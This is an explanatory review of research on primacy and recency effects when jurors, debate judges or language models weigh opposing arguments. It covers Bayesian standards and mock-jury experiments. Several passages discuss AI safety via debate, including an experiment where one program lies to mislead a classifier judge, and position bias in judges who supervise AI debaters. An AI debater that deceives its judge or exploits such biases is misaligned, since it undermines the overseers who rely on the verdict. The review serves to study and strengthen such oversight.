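# Primacy and recency effects when people judge opposing arguments in sequence

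## What an order effect is and how it is measured

An order effect is a change in the verdict caused only by swapping the order in which the judge hears two opposing sides. "Judge" here means whoever decides between the sides, whether a juror, the adjudicator of a student debate, or a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text). The official in charge of a courtroom is called the trial judge. Psychologists have studied order effects since at least the 1950s, mostly with mock jurors, who are volunteers deciding a simulated or summarised case. Some studies have found an advantage for the side heard first, some for the side heard second, and some have found no effect. AI researchers have recently begun studying order effects too, because some methods of supervising AI systems rely on a judge to pick the better of two machine-written cases.

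In an invented example, 200 people judge a dispute between a landlord and a tenant over a deposit. Everyone reads both statements, but half read the landlord's first and half read the tenant's first. The landlord wins 70% of the verdicts when his statement comes first and 60% when it comes last. His average over the two orders, 65%, reflects the strength of his case, and the 10-point difference is the order effect. The tenant also does better going first, winning 40% of the verdicts rather than 30%, so across both orders the side read first wins 55% of the time. A study that only put the landlord first could not separate the effect of order from the strength of his case.

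To measure an order effect, researchers need to run each case in both orders, which is called counterbalancing. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates between language models about short detective stories. They picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This difference may not come from speaking order. There were only four stories, and the correct side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two, so the first two may just have been easier.

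A side's speaking position is its place in the sequence of speeches, not the case it argues. An order effect is called a primacy effect if it favours the side or evidence heard first, and a recency effect if it favours the side or evidence heard last. When two sides speak once each, the side that speaks first cannot also speak last, so swapping their order measures only the net difference between the advantages of the two positions. A net difference of zero can mean that position had no effect, or that speaking first and speaking last helped about equally.

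How a researcher collects opinions also matters. The judge may state an opinion after each speech or item of evidence (step-by-step judgment) or state one opinion after hearing everything (end-of-sequence judgment). Much of the theory in this field, including Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model, concerns the difference between the two.

### Three experimental designs

The simplest design gives each side one uninterrupted block. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, wrote a summary of a criminal case with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, and showed it to 159 people online. About half the participants read the prosecution's block first, and the order of items inside each block never changed. Among those who gave an opinion after every item, the average final probability of guilt was 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48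 when the defence came last, a clear recency effect. Among those who judged each block as a whole, the two orders produced no detectable difference. This second group gave an opinion at the halfway point as well as at the end, so the term "end-of-sequence" is slightly inaccurate for their judgments.

In debates the sides usually alternate. Liu and colleagues' debaters took six turns: each side described the scene, then each argued, then each rebutted. The side that opened spoke in turns one, three and five. Most speeches therefore came between two opposing ones, so a side's whole case has less chance to benefit from its position. Swapping the order still changes who frames the dispute and who has the final word. Some formats let one side do both. In American criminal trials, as Qiao and Lagnado point out, the prosecution gives the first closing argument, the defence answers, and the prosecution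 then rebuts. Swapping the parties there would compare speaking first and last with speaking in the middle.

Other experiments keep the two sides in the same order and rearrange the evidence within one side's case. A prosecutor might present evidence in the order in which the events happened (story order), or witness by witness, so that the events come out of sequence (witness order). Any resulting change in the verdict is an effect of how the case was arranged. It is not an order effect as defined above, because the sides have not swapped places, and it does not show whether arguing first or last is better. Discussions of order in legal judgment often treat the two kinds of result together, which probably explains some of the apparent contradictions in the literature.

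### When an order effect is an error

The usual standard for a fixed body of evidence is Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for revising a belief in light of new information. It is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of guilt after an item of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the item's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that item if the defendant is guilty divided by the probability of seeing it if the defendant is innocent.

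Suppose a juror starts with a 50% probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecution's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the defence's a ratio of 1/3.

- Prosecution first: 1 × 3 × 1/3 = 1. The probability of guilt goes from 50% to 75% and back to 50%.
- Defence first: 1 × 1/3 × 3 = 1. The probability goes from 50% to 25% and back to 50%.

The two orders first move the juror's belief in opposite directions, but it ends at the same value. This holds even if the two items bear on each other, for example because the defence evidence discredits a prosecution witness. The ratio for the second item must then take the first into account, so an item's ratio can depend on when it arrives, but the two ratios still have the same product. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (Trueblood and Busemeyer, 2012) states the requirement as p(H | A, B) = p(H | B, A), meaning that the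 probability of a hypothesis H must be the same whether A comes before or after B.

Bergus and colleagues (1998) found a recency effect when they asked 315 physicians how likely it was that a patient had an infection. The average estimate began at 0.67. In one group, it rose to 0.78 after the physicians read the history and physical examination, then fell to 0.51 after they read the laboratory results. The other group read the laboratory results first, and its estimate fell to 0.44, then rose to 0.59 after the history and examination. Converting these averages to odds shows roughly where the difference arose. The history and examination multiplied the odds by about 1.8 in either position, while the laboratory results multiplied them by 0.39 when read first and 0.29 when read last. Nearly all of the recency effect therefore came from the weight physicians gave the laboratory results. Heard,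 Rakow and Foulsham (2018) revisited the task with different presentation formats and found no order effect, according to *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025).

Bayes' rule allows a judge to take the order into account if the order is itself informative. For example, a juror might reasonably wonder why the prosecution held back a document until the last day. Wojciechowski and colleagues note that one can always treat the order as further evidence in the calculation, but they call this post hoc because it does not indicate whether to expect primacy, recency or neither. In an experiment that assigns the order at random, the timing carries no information about the case, although the participants may not know that.

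People can show no order effect and still reason poorly. Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants for the two probabilities that make up each likelihood ratio, then used each person's answers to calculate what Bayes' rule implied for that person. The step-by-step group, which showed the recency effect, stayed fairly close to these predictions at each stage. They were therefore multiplying roughly correctly, and the order probably affected how strong they thought each item was. The group that judged whole blocks showed no order effect, but when the defence came last, they put the probability of guilt at 0.50 on average, while their own answers implied 0.63.

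### The advantage of replying

Everything so far assumes that both orders deliver the same content, but this isn't true when speakers can reply live. The second speaker has heard the first, can target the weakest point of the opposing case, and in a closing speech can add claims that nobody will answer. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, model debate as a way for an uninformed listener to extract information from two informed opponents. On that view, a listener who is swayed by a well-aimed reply has made no error, because the reply was informative. But the listener should discount a claim that went unanswered only because time ran out. The last speaker's win rate combines the effects of informative replies and unanswered claims with any bias due to position alone.

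The separation matters in AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure for questions too hard for people to judge unaided. The verdict may also serve as a training signal. In the scheme described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), human judgment at the end of the debate determines the reward for both debaters. A judge with a position bias would then reward systems partly for when they spoke.

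Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which no such bias was possible. Two programs had access to an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a simple image classifier, did not. One program was honest and the other tried to make the judge name the wrong digit. They took turns revealing single pixels, four in all. The judge then received the four pixels together and was given no information about who had revealed each one or when. The honest program won 51.0% of the games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. Since the judge had no access to the order, the 17-point gap must come from choosing pixels in response to the opponent's choices.

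The advantage of moving second depended on the rules of the game. When the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest program won 83.8% of games moving first and 86.7% moving second, a gap of about 3 points. A liar who could change the lie to fit the pixels already revealed gained far more from moving second. Unlike people in a spoken argument, the programs could not lie about a pixel, so the figures show that replying can be an advantage, but not how large that advantage would be in a courtroom.

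Because human judges know who spoke first, researchers need another way to separate the effect of position from the advantage of being able to reply. They can fix the text of both cases in advance, with neither side responding to the other, and swap only the order in which judges read them. Any difference in judgments between the two orders is then due to position. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements to address the asymmetry between the first and second speakers, and these would serve the same purpose in a debate of several rounds. A language model judge may also show list-position bias, choosing an answer because of where the prompt lists it, regardless of the order of the speeches. Researchers have to test for this by swapping the listed order separately.

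Irving and colleagues also propose asking the judge for an opinion after different statements, to see whether the verdict is stabilizing or still changes with each new speech. But Qiao and Lagnado found a recency effect only where people judged the last block item by item, so asking for repeated opinions might help to cause these changes.

### How large is large?

Most studies report the gap between the two orders in percentage points, which is easy to read. The landlord's gap was 10 points. In a study by McKenzie and colleagues (2002), mock jurors weighed a strong prosecution against a weak defence. Wojciechowski and colleagues report that the jurors' average probability of guilt was 0.72 with the defence last and 0.75 with the prosecution last, a gap of 3 points in the direction of recency. Qiao and Lagnado's step-by-step gap was 19 points.

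For verdicts, researchers often report an odds ratio instead, which is the odds of winning from one position divided by the odds of winning from the other. A 70% win rate is odds of 2.33 and a 60% win rate is odds of 1.5, so the landlord's odds ratio is about 1.6. The same percentage-point gap gives a larger odds ratio when one side has a very strong case. If the landlord had won 95% of the verdicts when speaking first and 85% when speaking last, the gap would still be 10 points, but the odds ratio would be about 3.4.

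Order effects on ratings are measured as a standardised difference, which is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual ratings). Qiao and Lagnado's 19-point difference is about 0.8 on this measure, estimated from their test statistic. An order effect on ratings may not change the verdict. Qiao and Lagnado cite an experiment by Maegherman and colleagues (2022) in which the order of evidence changed the judged likelihood of guilt but not conviction rates.

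Authors also differ in whether they report the full swing between two conditions or half of it. Liu and colleagues report that rhetorical tricks such as needless jargon moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. They used a logistic regression (a statistical model of the odds of a verdict) and took half the difference between when the tricks helped one side and when they helped the other. Their result for speaking order, 63% against 41%, is a full swing of 22 points, so the figure comparable to 8.6 is 11.

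Chance variation limits the precision of all these measures. With 100 readers in each order, the landlord's 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so a researcher could not rule out that position had no effect. Detecting a gap of that size four times out of five would take around 350 readers in each order. Qiao and Lagnado had about 40 people for each combination of order and response mode, which was enough to find a 19-point difference in average ratings but too few to rule out a 5-point difference.

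## The case that the first speaker has the advantage

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Hansen Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion," which held that the side people hear first persuades them more than the side they hear second. He gave college students a document arguing one side of a controversial issue, such as the protective tariff or the future of monogamous marriage, then a second document arguing the opposite. The first document had more influence on the students' beliefs whichever position it took, so better arguments on one side could not explain the result.

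There are good reasons to expect that the first speaker generally has the advantage. The first speaker addresses people who are fresh and have heard no opposing argument. By the time the opponent starts, the audience may already have an opinion, which the opponent has to change. If that opinion also affects how the audience interprets the reply, the opponent's best points will be less persuasive. On this view, a prosecutor who opens a trial or a team that opens a debate has an advantage that an equally strong reply will not cancel.

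### Lund's law and its conditions

Psychologists generally accepted Lund's result until 1950, when Harvey Cromwell reported a recency effect. In 1957, Carl Hovland, who led a research programme on persuasion at Yale, published a volume of experiments with several colleagues, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. In one chapter, Hovland and Wallace Mandell repeated Lund's experiment with new groups and found no consistent primacy effect. They concluded that the first side does not necessarily have the advantage when different people present the two sides.

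Other chapters identified conditions that do produce primacy, including public commitment. Hovland, Enid Campbell and Timothy Brock asked some participants to write down their opinion after the first side only, and led them to expect that other people would read it. The second side then had less effect on them than on people who had not done so. Stating an opinion on an anonymous questionnaire did not significantly reduce the second side's effect, so public commitment probably mattered because others would see participants change their minds. Jurors rarely face this pressure halfway through a trial, since courts usually tell them not to discuss the case until the end.

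Abraham Luchins found a much larger primacy effect using a different task. He wrote one paragraph in which a boy called Jim behaved sociably and another in which he kept to himself, then joined them into a single description. Of the readers who saw the sociable paragraph first, 78% judged Jim to be friendly, compared with only 18% of those who saw it second. But these readers were judging one person from what looked like one account, and they had no reason to expect a contradiction. The effect weakened when Luchins warned readers about first impressions or gave them something else to do between the paragraphs. Jurors know from the start that they will hear a second side, and there is often a break before they do, so Luchins's 60-point gap is a poor guide to what happens in court.

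By the 1960s, researchers had moved from seeking a general law to seeking the variables that produce each effect. Rosnow, Holz and Levin (1966), in *Differential Effects of Complementary and Competing Variables in Primacy-Recency*, noted that many variables could influence the result and that attempts to fit several of them into one theory had not fully succeeded.

### Why an early start might help

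One explanation is attention decrement, in which people pay less attention to each successive item. Suppose a judge hears four equally strong points from one side and then four from the other, and gives each point 10% less weight than the one before. The first side's points then carry about 60% of the total weight. If the sides alternate point by point, as in many debates, the first side's share falls to about 53%. Attention decrement therefore predicts a much larger advantage for the first speaker when each side presents its whole case in one block.

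Krugman (1965), writing about advertising, cites Hermann Ebbinghaus's finding that people remember the first and last items in a series best, especially when the material is meaningless to them. If verdicts depended on how much of each case the judge could recall, both the first and last speakers would benefit.

People might also attend more closely to early items because they are using them to form an opinion, rather than because they tire later. Dennis and Ahn, in *Primacy in causal strength judgments*, tried to separate these possibilities. They showed 17 students a series of 40 patients and told them whether each patient had eaten a certain plant and whether the patient had a certain reaction. Most cases in one half of the series suggested that the plant caused the reaction, while most in the other half suggested that the plant prevented it. Over the whole series, the plant made no difference.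 The students rated the plant's effect on a scale from −100 (strongly prevents the reaction) to 100 (strongly causes it). The average rating was 17 when the causal evidence came first and −3 when it came second.

Dennis and Ahn then ran a larger experiment with 62 students, some of whom could earn a reward for an accurate final judgment. If boredom were producing the effect, the reward should have weakened it. They concluded from this and a further experiment that fatigue was an unlikely explanation. They also cite Chapman (1991), who made participants type the first letter of every symptom they saw, to keep them attentive, and still found order effects. These experiments involved a single stream of data with no opposing speakers. Dennis and Ahn also note that some earlier studies of causal judgment had found primacy, others recency, and others no effect.

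Another explanation is anchoring, in which the judge forms an opinion from the first evidence and then adjusts it too little as more arrives. The Bonn Institute, a German journalism organisation, describes an experiment in which observers watched a person answer a series of questions. They thought a person who started well and then made mistakes was more intelligent than one who started badly and then improved. The researchers had expected the person who improved to make the better impression.

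A judge might also read later evidence as favouring whichever side is already ahead, which psychologists call predecisional distortion. This differs from anchoring, though both can produce the same result. The juror from the earlier section should go from 50% to 75% after the prosecution's evidence and back to 50% after the defence's. An anchored juror recognises how strong the defence evidence is but stops adjusting at, say, 60%. A juror who distorts the evidence takes its likelihood ratio to be 1/2 instead of 1/3, applies Bayes' rule correctly with that wrong ratio, and also finishes at 60%. If the defence goes first and the same thing happens, both jurors finish at 40%, so the order effect is 20 points in each case. Researchers therefore can't tell the two explanations apart from the final probabilities alone, and have to ask what the juror thought of each item of evidence.

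### Carlson and Russo's experiments

Kurt Carlson and J. Edward Russo of Cornell University did this with mock jurors in 2001. In their first experiment, according to the American Psychological Association's press release *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), 126 students judged a civil case and another 122 judged a criminal one. They first watched a 20-minute video, made for jurors in Wisconsin, that told them not to form hasty opinions. They then read the background facts and opening arguments, followed by sworn statements from witnesses. As they read, they marked which party each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards, and how confident they were that this verdict would win. They gave a final verdict without looking back. The second experiment used the same method with 148 people from the jury pools at a county courthouse in Wisconsin.

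Researchers measure distortion against how the evidence looks to someone who isn't leaning either way. In the usual method, which Marshall (2015) explains in *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence*, a separate control group rates each item outside the decision, for example by seeing each one attached to a different case. The researcher subtracts the control group's average from the participant's rating and counts the difference as positive if it favours the side the participant was leaning towards. Suppose the control group gives a witness statement an average of 5 on a scale where 1 favours the defendant and 9 favours the plaintiff. If a juror rates it 6, the distortion is +1 if the juror was leaning towards the plaintiff and −1 if the juror was leaning towards the defendant.

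Carlson and Russo found some distortion towards the leading verdict in 75% of students and 85% of prospective jurors. The distortion increased with confidence in that verdict and was about twice as large among the prospective jurors. Carlson and Russo suggested that the prospective jurors arrived with stronger beliefs, became confident earlier, and therefore distorted more. Carlson said in HealthDay's *I, the Jury, Could Be Biased* (2001) that the process begins with a leaning "based upon some case-specific information".

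Even if people's ratings varied only randomly around the control average, about half of people would show a positive average distortion. The 75% and 85% are well above that, but they do not mean that three quarters or more of jurors were seriously biased.

Comparing a person's ratings with the same person's leaning has another problem. Some people may find the plaintiff's kind of evidence more convincing than most people do. They would rate each item as more favourable to the plaintiff than the control group did and would also lean towards the plaintiff. The calculation would count this as distortion even if the leaning had no influence on the ratings. Earlier evidence can also legitimately change what a later item implies, and a control group that sees the item on its own will miss this. Marshall also notes that none of Carlson and Russo's evidence clearly supported either side. This may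 have exaggerated the distortion, because ambiguous evidence is easier to interpret in favour of either side.

Carlson and Russo's results are about how people interpret evidence. Scientific American's headline, *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*, goes further than its article, which reports distorted ratings but no change in verdicts. The press release reports no change in verdicts either. To show that an early leaning changes verdicts, a researcher would have to create the leaning by randomly assigning the order of presentation, then compare the final verdicts.

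### Primacy in simulated trials

Two experiments from the early 1980s linked early evidence to judgments of guilt. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982), D. C. Pennington simulated a rape trial, keeping the structure of a criminal trial but varying the order of the witnesses and of the testimony each one gave. Mock jurors returned guilty verdicts most often when the witnesses who most strongly suggested guilt came first and began with their most incriminating testimony. Pennington ran the simulation because he thought that earlier studies of order had not reproduced courtroom procedure adequately. Those studies had led John Thibaut and Laurens Walker to claim that recency effects were pervasive in criminal trials.

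This is good evidence that a prosecutor should not save the best witness for last. It is weaker evidence for Lund's law, because Pennington apparently changed the order of the evidence but not which side went first. Opening with its best witness could help the prosecution even if going second would help it more.

Philip Tetlock's 1983 experiment was closer to a test of Lund's law. He gave participants a mixture of incriminating and exculpatory evidence about a defendant and varied which kind came first. Participants who did not expect to justify their decision thought the defendant more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came first. This primacy effect disappeared among participants who learned before reading the evidence that they would have to explain their views. It remained among those who learned this only after reading, which suggests that accountability changed how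 people processed the evidence and not just how they reported their opinions. Tetlock proposed that people who expected to explain their views paid more attention to all the evidence and were more willing to revise a first impression.

Real jurors are probably more like the accountable group, because they know from the beginning that they will have to discuss the case with other jurors, although they may not have to justify their votes in detail. Accountability had the opposite effect to the public commitment studied in Hovland's volume, and the reason seems to be timing. People who expect to defend a judgment they have not yet made have a reason to consider both sides, but once they have announced an opinion after hearing only one side, they have a reason to stick to it.

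### From an early leaning to a verdict

Predecisional distortion helps the side the judge already favours, which may not be the side that spoke first. Suppose two cases are equally strong, and an early leaning adds *d* percentage points to the chance that the favoured side wins. If a fraction *q* of jurors lean towards the first speaker, that speaker wins 50 + *d*(2*q* − 1) per cent of verdicts. If *d* is 10 and jurors' leanings are evenly divided, the first speaker wins 50 per cent, even though every juror is biased. If 70 per cent lean towards the first speaker, the first speaker wins 54 per cent. Each side would then win 54 per cent when going first and 46 per cent when going second, an order effect of 8 percentage points.

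The size of the order effect therefore depends heavily on *q*, which Carlson and Russo's percentages do not measure. *q* is probably high when people hear one side's whole case before the other side says anything, as Lund's students did. In Carlson and Russo's experiments, participants read the opening arguments before the first witness statement, so their leanings could have gone either way. In a real trial, too, the defence can often make its opening statement before any witness appears. Even if most jurors decide after the opening statements, as some trial lawyers claim, they might decide for the side that opened second.

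A leaning may also come from outside the speeches. The prospective jurors already held their stronger beliefs when they arrived at the courthouse, and Hope, Memon and McGeorge, in *Understanding pretrial publicity*, studied predecisional distortion in mock jurors exposed to negative pretrial publicity. If one side has a much better case, jurors may lean towards it whichever side speaks first. Distortion would then exaggerate the strength of the better case without giving the first speaker an advantage.

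Marshall tested each step from the order of evidence to the verdict. She recruited 301 people online to judge a man accused of embezzlement and analysed the 265 who passed an attention check. Each read six pieces of evidence, of which one strongly favoured guilt, one strongly favoured innocence and four were roughly neutral. Half the participants read the strong prosecution evidence first and the strong defence evidence last, and the other half read the items in reverse order. They rated each item and stated their leaning as they went. A control group of 106 people had rated the same items attached to unrelated cases.

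The order did change how people read the evidence. When the prosecution's strong evidence came first, people rated the later items as more favourable to the prosecution, by about half a standard deviation (estimated from Marshall's test statistic). Marshall assigned the order at random, so pre-existing differences between participants are unlikely to explain this. The effect appeared at the second, fourth and sixth positions but not at the third and fifth. The result at the sixth position is harder to interpret, because this last item was always strong evidence for the side that had not gone first. If people rated strong evidence more cautiously during a trial than the control group did, that would look like distortion towards the first side.

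The order had no detectable effect on the verdicts. About 74% of participants acquitted, and Marshall suggests that this reluctance to convict may have hidden an effect. With roughly 130 people in each order, the margin of error on the gap in conviction rates was about 11 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a modest primacy effect. The strong opposing evidence at the end may also have cancelled the advantage of the early lead. Participants' confidence in their current verdict fell when they reached that last item.

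Consumer research offers better evidence for a first-speaker advantage. Marshall describes a study by Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) in which participants chose between two similarly attractive backpacks after reading six pieces of information. The first piece favoured one backpack, the fourth favoured the other, and the rest were neutral. Participants chose the backpack favoured first more often than chance would predict, and they also judged the fourth piece to be less favourable to the other backpack than it was. In another study by the same researchers, a similar order led more people to choose a product they had earlier rated as inferior.

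These studies show that an early lead can change a final choice. But the rival backpack's best information came in the middle of the sequence, followed by two neutral items, whereas Marshall's opposing evidence came last. In a trial or a debate, the opponent can usually save its best argument for the end of its case, and if it speaks last, that argument may be the last thing the judge hears.

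## The case that the last speaker has the advantage

By the time a judge decides, they have probably forgotten more of the first speaker's case than the last speaker's, because they heard it earlier. In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell used this difference to predict when the last speaker should have the advantage and when it should disappear. Later experiments with legal evidence also found recency effects, but mostly in single sittings, where forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause.

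### Forgetting and the timing of the verdict

People forget new material quickly at first, then more slowly. Suppose a side's case has a strength of 100 when the judge has just heard it, 40 after a week and 30 after two weeks. If the judge hears the sides a week apart and decides straight after the second, the first side's case is at 40 and the last side's is at 100. If the judge waits another week before deciding, the figures are 30 and 40. The last side's lead shrinks from 60 to 10 because its case is newer and so fades faster during that week. When the judge hears the sides back to back, both cases are about the same age whenever the verdict comes, so forgetting should favour neither.

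Miller and Campbell tested this with an edited transcript of a real lawsuit for damages over an allegedly defective vaporizer. They put all the material favouring the plaintiff, including the lawyer's speeches and the cross-examination of defence witnesses, into one block and all the material favouring the defence into another. Participants received the two blocks in either order, back to back or a week apart, and gave their opinion immediately or a week later.

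| Gap between the sides | Delay before the opinion | Strength left in the example (first side, last side) | Miller and Campbell's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100, 100 | No clear order effect |
| None | One week | 40, 40 | Primacy effect |
| One week | None | 40, 100 | Recency effect |
| One week | One week | 30, 40 | No clear order effect |

The recency effect appeared where forgetting should produce it, and disappeared after a further week's delay. But forgetting can't explain the primacy effect, because the first side's case is never the fresher of the two. A small, permanent bonus for going first could account for it. With a bonus of 10 in the example, the first side's share of the total strength, going down the table, is 52%, 56%, 33% and 50%. These shares fit the results well, but the example's numbers are invented, and others would fit less well. If this explanation is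 right, going first and going last both have an advantage, and the timing determines which is larger.

The evidence that forgetting causes the last speaker's advantage is also weak. Miller and Campbell tested participants' memory and found that it did not account for the changes in opinion. Chester Insko varied both intervals again in 1964, and his results only partly supported the predictions based on forgetting. Someone can forget every argument for the plaintiff and still remember having been convinced, and the few studies from this period that measured both memory and attitudes gave surprisingly little support to the idea that people are persuaded by the arguments they retain.

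Another way to test the idea is to fill the interval with distracting material instead of waiting a week. When 160 undergraduates read excerpts from a jury trial, they favoured the side they had read last and remembered more of its case. Putting material from another trial between the two sides should have made the recency effect larger, and putting it just before the opinion rating should have made it smaller. Neither placement had the expected effect, possibly because the extra material was too short to make people forget much.

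The forgetting argument is most plausible for a long trial in which one side finishes presenting its evidence weeks before the other and the jury decides soon after the trial ends. Forgetting gives the last speaker little advantage in a student debate, where the speeches follow one another and the adjudicator decides within the hour. Most of the experiments below are closer to the student debate.

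### Moving a whole side's case

Norman Anderson reported a recency effect in legal judgments in the same year as Miller and Campbell's experiment. His participants made a series of judgments as they received prosecution and defence evidence in different orders, and they gave more weight to the later evidence. Adrian Furnham's *The Robustness of the Recency Effect* replicated the finding in 1986. Both results concern the order of the two sides' evidence, so they are relevant to speaking position. However, Anderson asked for repeated judgments, as Qiao and Lagnado did when they found a recency effect, and courts do not ask jurors for a verdict after each witness.

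Other experiments that swapped the order of the sides gave mixed results. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) describes several. Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli (1972) varied which side went first and whether each side's arguments ran from weak to strong or from strong to weak. They found a significant recency effect in three of their four conditions. Vernon Stone (1969) found a clear primacy effect. His mock jurors read one side's case, marked a tentative verdict, read the other side's case and marked another. They all then heard a forceful final plea from the prosecution, whichever side had gone first, so his result is about the order of the main cases rather than who spoke last.

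Insko found in 1962 that the content of two opposing statements could determine whether the first or the second had the advantage. Some of his statements covered only the evidence for their own side, while others also discussed and dismissed the opposing evidence. He found a recency effect when the first statement ignored the opposing evidence and the second addressed it. With the order reversed, he found a primacy effect if participants knew at the outset that the facts were in dispute. In both cases the statement that addressed the opposing evidence had the advantage, and the last speaker can usually address that evidence more easily.

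### Moving one witness

Kristi Costabile and Stanley Klein ran four studies with mock jurors, published in 2005 as *Finishing Strong*. They kept the trial the same but changed when one critical piece of incriminating evidence appeared. Jurors were more likely to convict when the last witness gave this evidence than when the first witness did. Costabile and Klein found that recall mediated this effect. Jurors remembered the evidence better when it came late, and those who remembered it were more likely to convict.

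This supports the memory explanation better than Miller and Campbell's own recall data do. Recall plausibly matters more for a single item, since a juror who forgets the one damaging fact in a trial has lost most of the reason to convict. But the researchers randomly assigned the position of the evidence, not how well jurors remembered it, so jurors may have remembered the evidence because they found it convincing.

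Costabile and Klein's findings suggest that a prosecutor should present the most damaging evidence last, while Pennington's rape-trial simulation suggests presenting it early. Both studies changed the order of the evidence but not the order of the two sides.

Professional experience may not remove the effect. Enescu and Kuhn sent a filmed mock trial to 1,831 Swiss criminal trial judges, though not all of them necessarily replied. The film presented a forensic expert, an eyewitness and an alibi witness in every possible order. They found a recency effect, which depended on an eyewitness for the defence. Qiao and Lagnado list further recency effects with alibis, eyewitnesses, DNA, hair, CCTV footage and shoe prints. If a case has only one incriminating item and one exonerating item, changing their order also changes which side goes last. In a longer trial, changing the order of witnesses need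 not change which side goes last, and a side that speaks first can still arrange its own witnesses in whatever order works best.

### Engel, Timme and Glöckner's experiments

The best evidence here for a last-speaker advantage comes from two online experiments in Engel, Timme and Glöckner's *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments* (2020). The participants, most of them in their twenties, judged whether an employee called Hans H. had stolen €5,200 from his company's safe. The evidence against him was that only eight people could open the safe, a technician was "at least 99%" sure he had seen Hans leaving the office, and a car like Hans's had left the building soon after the theft. In Hans's favour, a colleague had seen him across town at a time when he could hardly have got there from the office. Participants saw each item once, with a short comment from the prosecution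 or defence, and could not go back. They were told to convict only if the evidence left no reasonable doubt.

In the first experiment, 221 people saw either all the incriminating evidence before the exculpatory evidence, or the two mixed throughout. About half of each group were also asked midway which way they were leaning, which Engel and colleagues expected to strengthen any primacy effect. Participants who had seen only incriminating evidence by then tended to lean towards guilt. But only 32% of those who saw the incriminating evidence first convicted at the end, compared with 40% of those who saw the mixed order, according to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, citing the published paper.

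That 8-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.21), but the gap in the judged probability of guilt was statistically significant. The mixed order also ended with an item in Hans's favour, so the other group's lower probability can't have come simply from hearing defence evidence last. It may reflect the whole run of exculpatory items in the second half.

The first experiment did not reverse the order of the sides, so Engel and colleagues ran another with 332 people and added an order in which the exculpatory evidence came first. The table gives the results their statistical model predicts for participants who stated a leaning halfway through.

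| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilt halfway | Final probability of guilt | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Exculpatory first | 12% | 64% | 58% |

The group most inclined to convict halfway was the least likely to convict at the end. The corresponding conviction rates among participants who never stated a leaning were 28%, 41% and 55%, so asking for one made almost no difference. Across all participants, reversing the order of the evidence changed the conviction rate by about 26 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The recency effect on the judged probability of guilt was smaller, at 11 points among those who stated a leaning and 15 among those who did not. A modest change in belief can change many verdicts if many people are close to the point where they would convict.

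Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of speaking first or last, because the researchers changed the position of essentially all of each side's evidence. It still differed from a full trial, since the lawyers made only brief comments on individual items, nobody gave a closing speech, and the participants did not deliberate.

The title of the 2017 version recommends giving the defendant the last word, as German law does, to prevent false convictions. The experiments only partly support this. Engel and colleagues chose a version of the case in which the evidence, combined mathematically, made Hans more than 99.9% likely to be guilty, so most of the extra acquittals would have been mistakes. The same recency effect might protect an innocent defendant, but testing that would require a weaker case against him.

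### What happens to the early impression

Engel and colleagues designed the experiments to test coherence-based reasoning, a theory in which people judge a case by finding an interpretation that makes as much of the evidence as possible fit together. On this theory, the evidence influences the verdict, and the emerging verdict also affects how people evaluate the evidence. A juror who is starting to believe that Hans is guilty finds the technician more reliable and the colleague's account less of an obstacle. Guilt then looks even more likely, and the juror's view of the evidence keeps changing until it fits together reasonably well. Psychologists call this change in how strong the evidence seems a coherence shift. It resembles predecisional distortion, but it can alter the juror's view of evidence already heard as well as new evidence.

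The theory allows for either order effect. People could fit the later evidence into an interpretation they formed early, which would produce primacy. But the newest evidence may receive more attention and have more influence on the final interpretation, which would produce recency. Engel and colleagues expected a leaning at the halfway point to favour primacy because it would strengthen the early interpretation.

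To measure coherence shifts, the researchers first asked participants to rate the same kinds of evidence in unrelated stories. In one, a woman is 99% certain that she recognises the man who left flowers on a colleague's desk. Participants then judged the theft and rated the corresponding evidence against Hans. On an 11-point scale, their ratings moved towards their chosen verdict by an average of 0.42 points in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. These shifts are small, and some of the change may have been participants justifying their verdict, because they gave the second ratings after reaching it.

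The shifts were about the same size whatever the order of the evidence. Engel and colleagues also tested whether the shifts explained the order effect and found that they did not, in contrast to earlier work on consumer and risky choices. People seem to reinterpret evidence to fit their conclusion, but in this study an early leaning did not determine that conclusion. The participants gave their leanings privately and knew that they could change their minds, unlike the people in Hovland's experiment on public commitment.

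The early leanings still mattered, however. Among participants who saw the evidence in the same order, those who leaned towards guilt halfway gave a final probability of guilt 24 points higher than those who leaned towards innocence. The share leaning towards guilt was 49 percentage points higher when the incriminating evidence came first than when the exculpatory evidence did. Multiplying the two figures gives an effect of about 12 points in favour of the side heard first. The other effects of order therefore favoured the side heard last by about 23 points, which leaves the 11-point recency effect in the table. The 12 points may be an overestimate, because some participants were probably readier from the start to believe that Hans was guilty.

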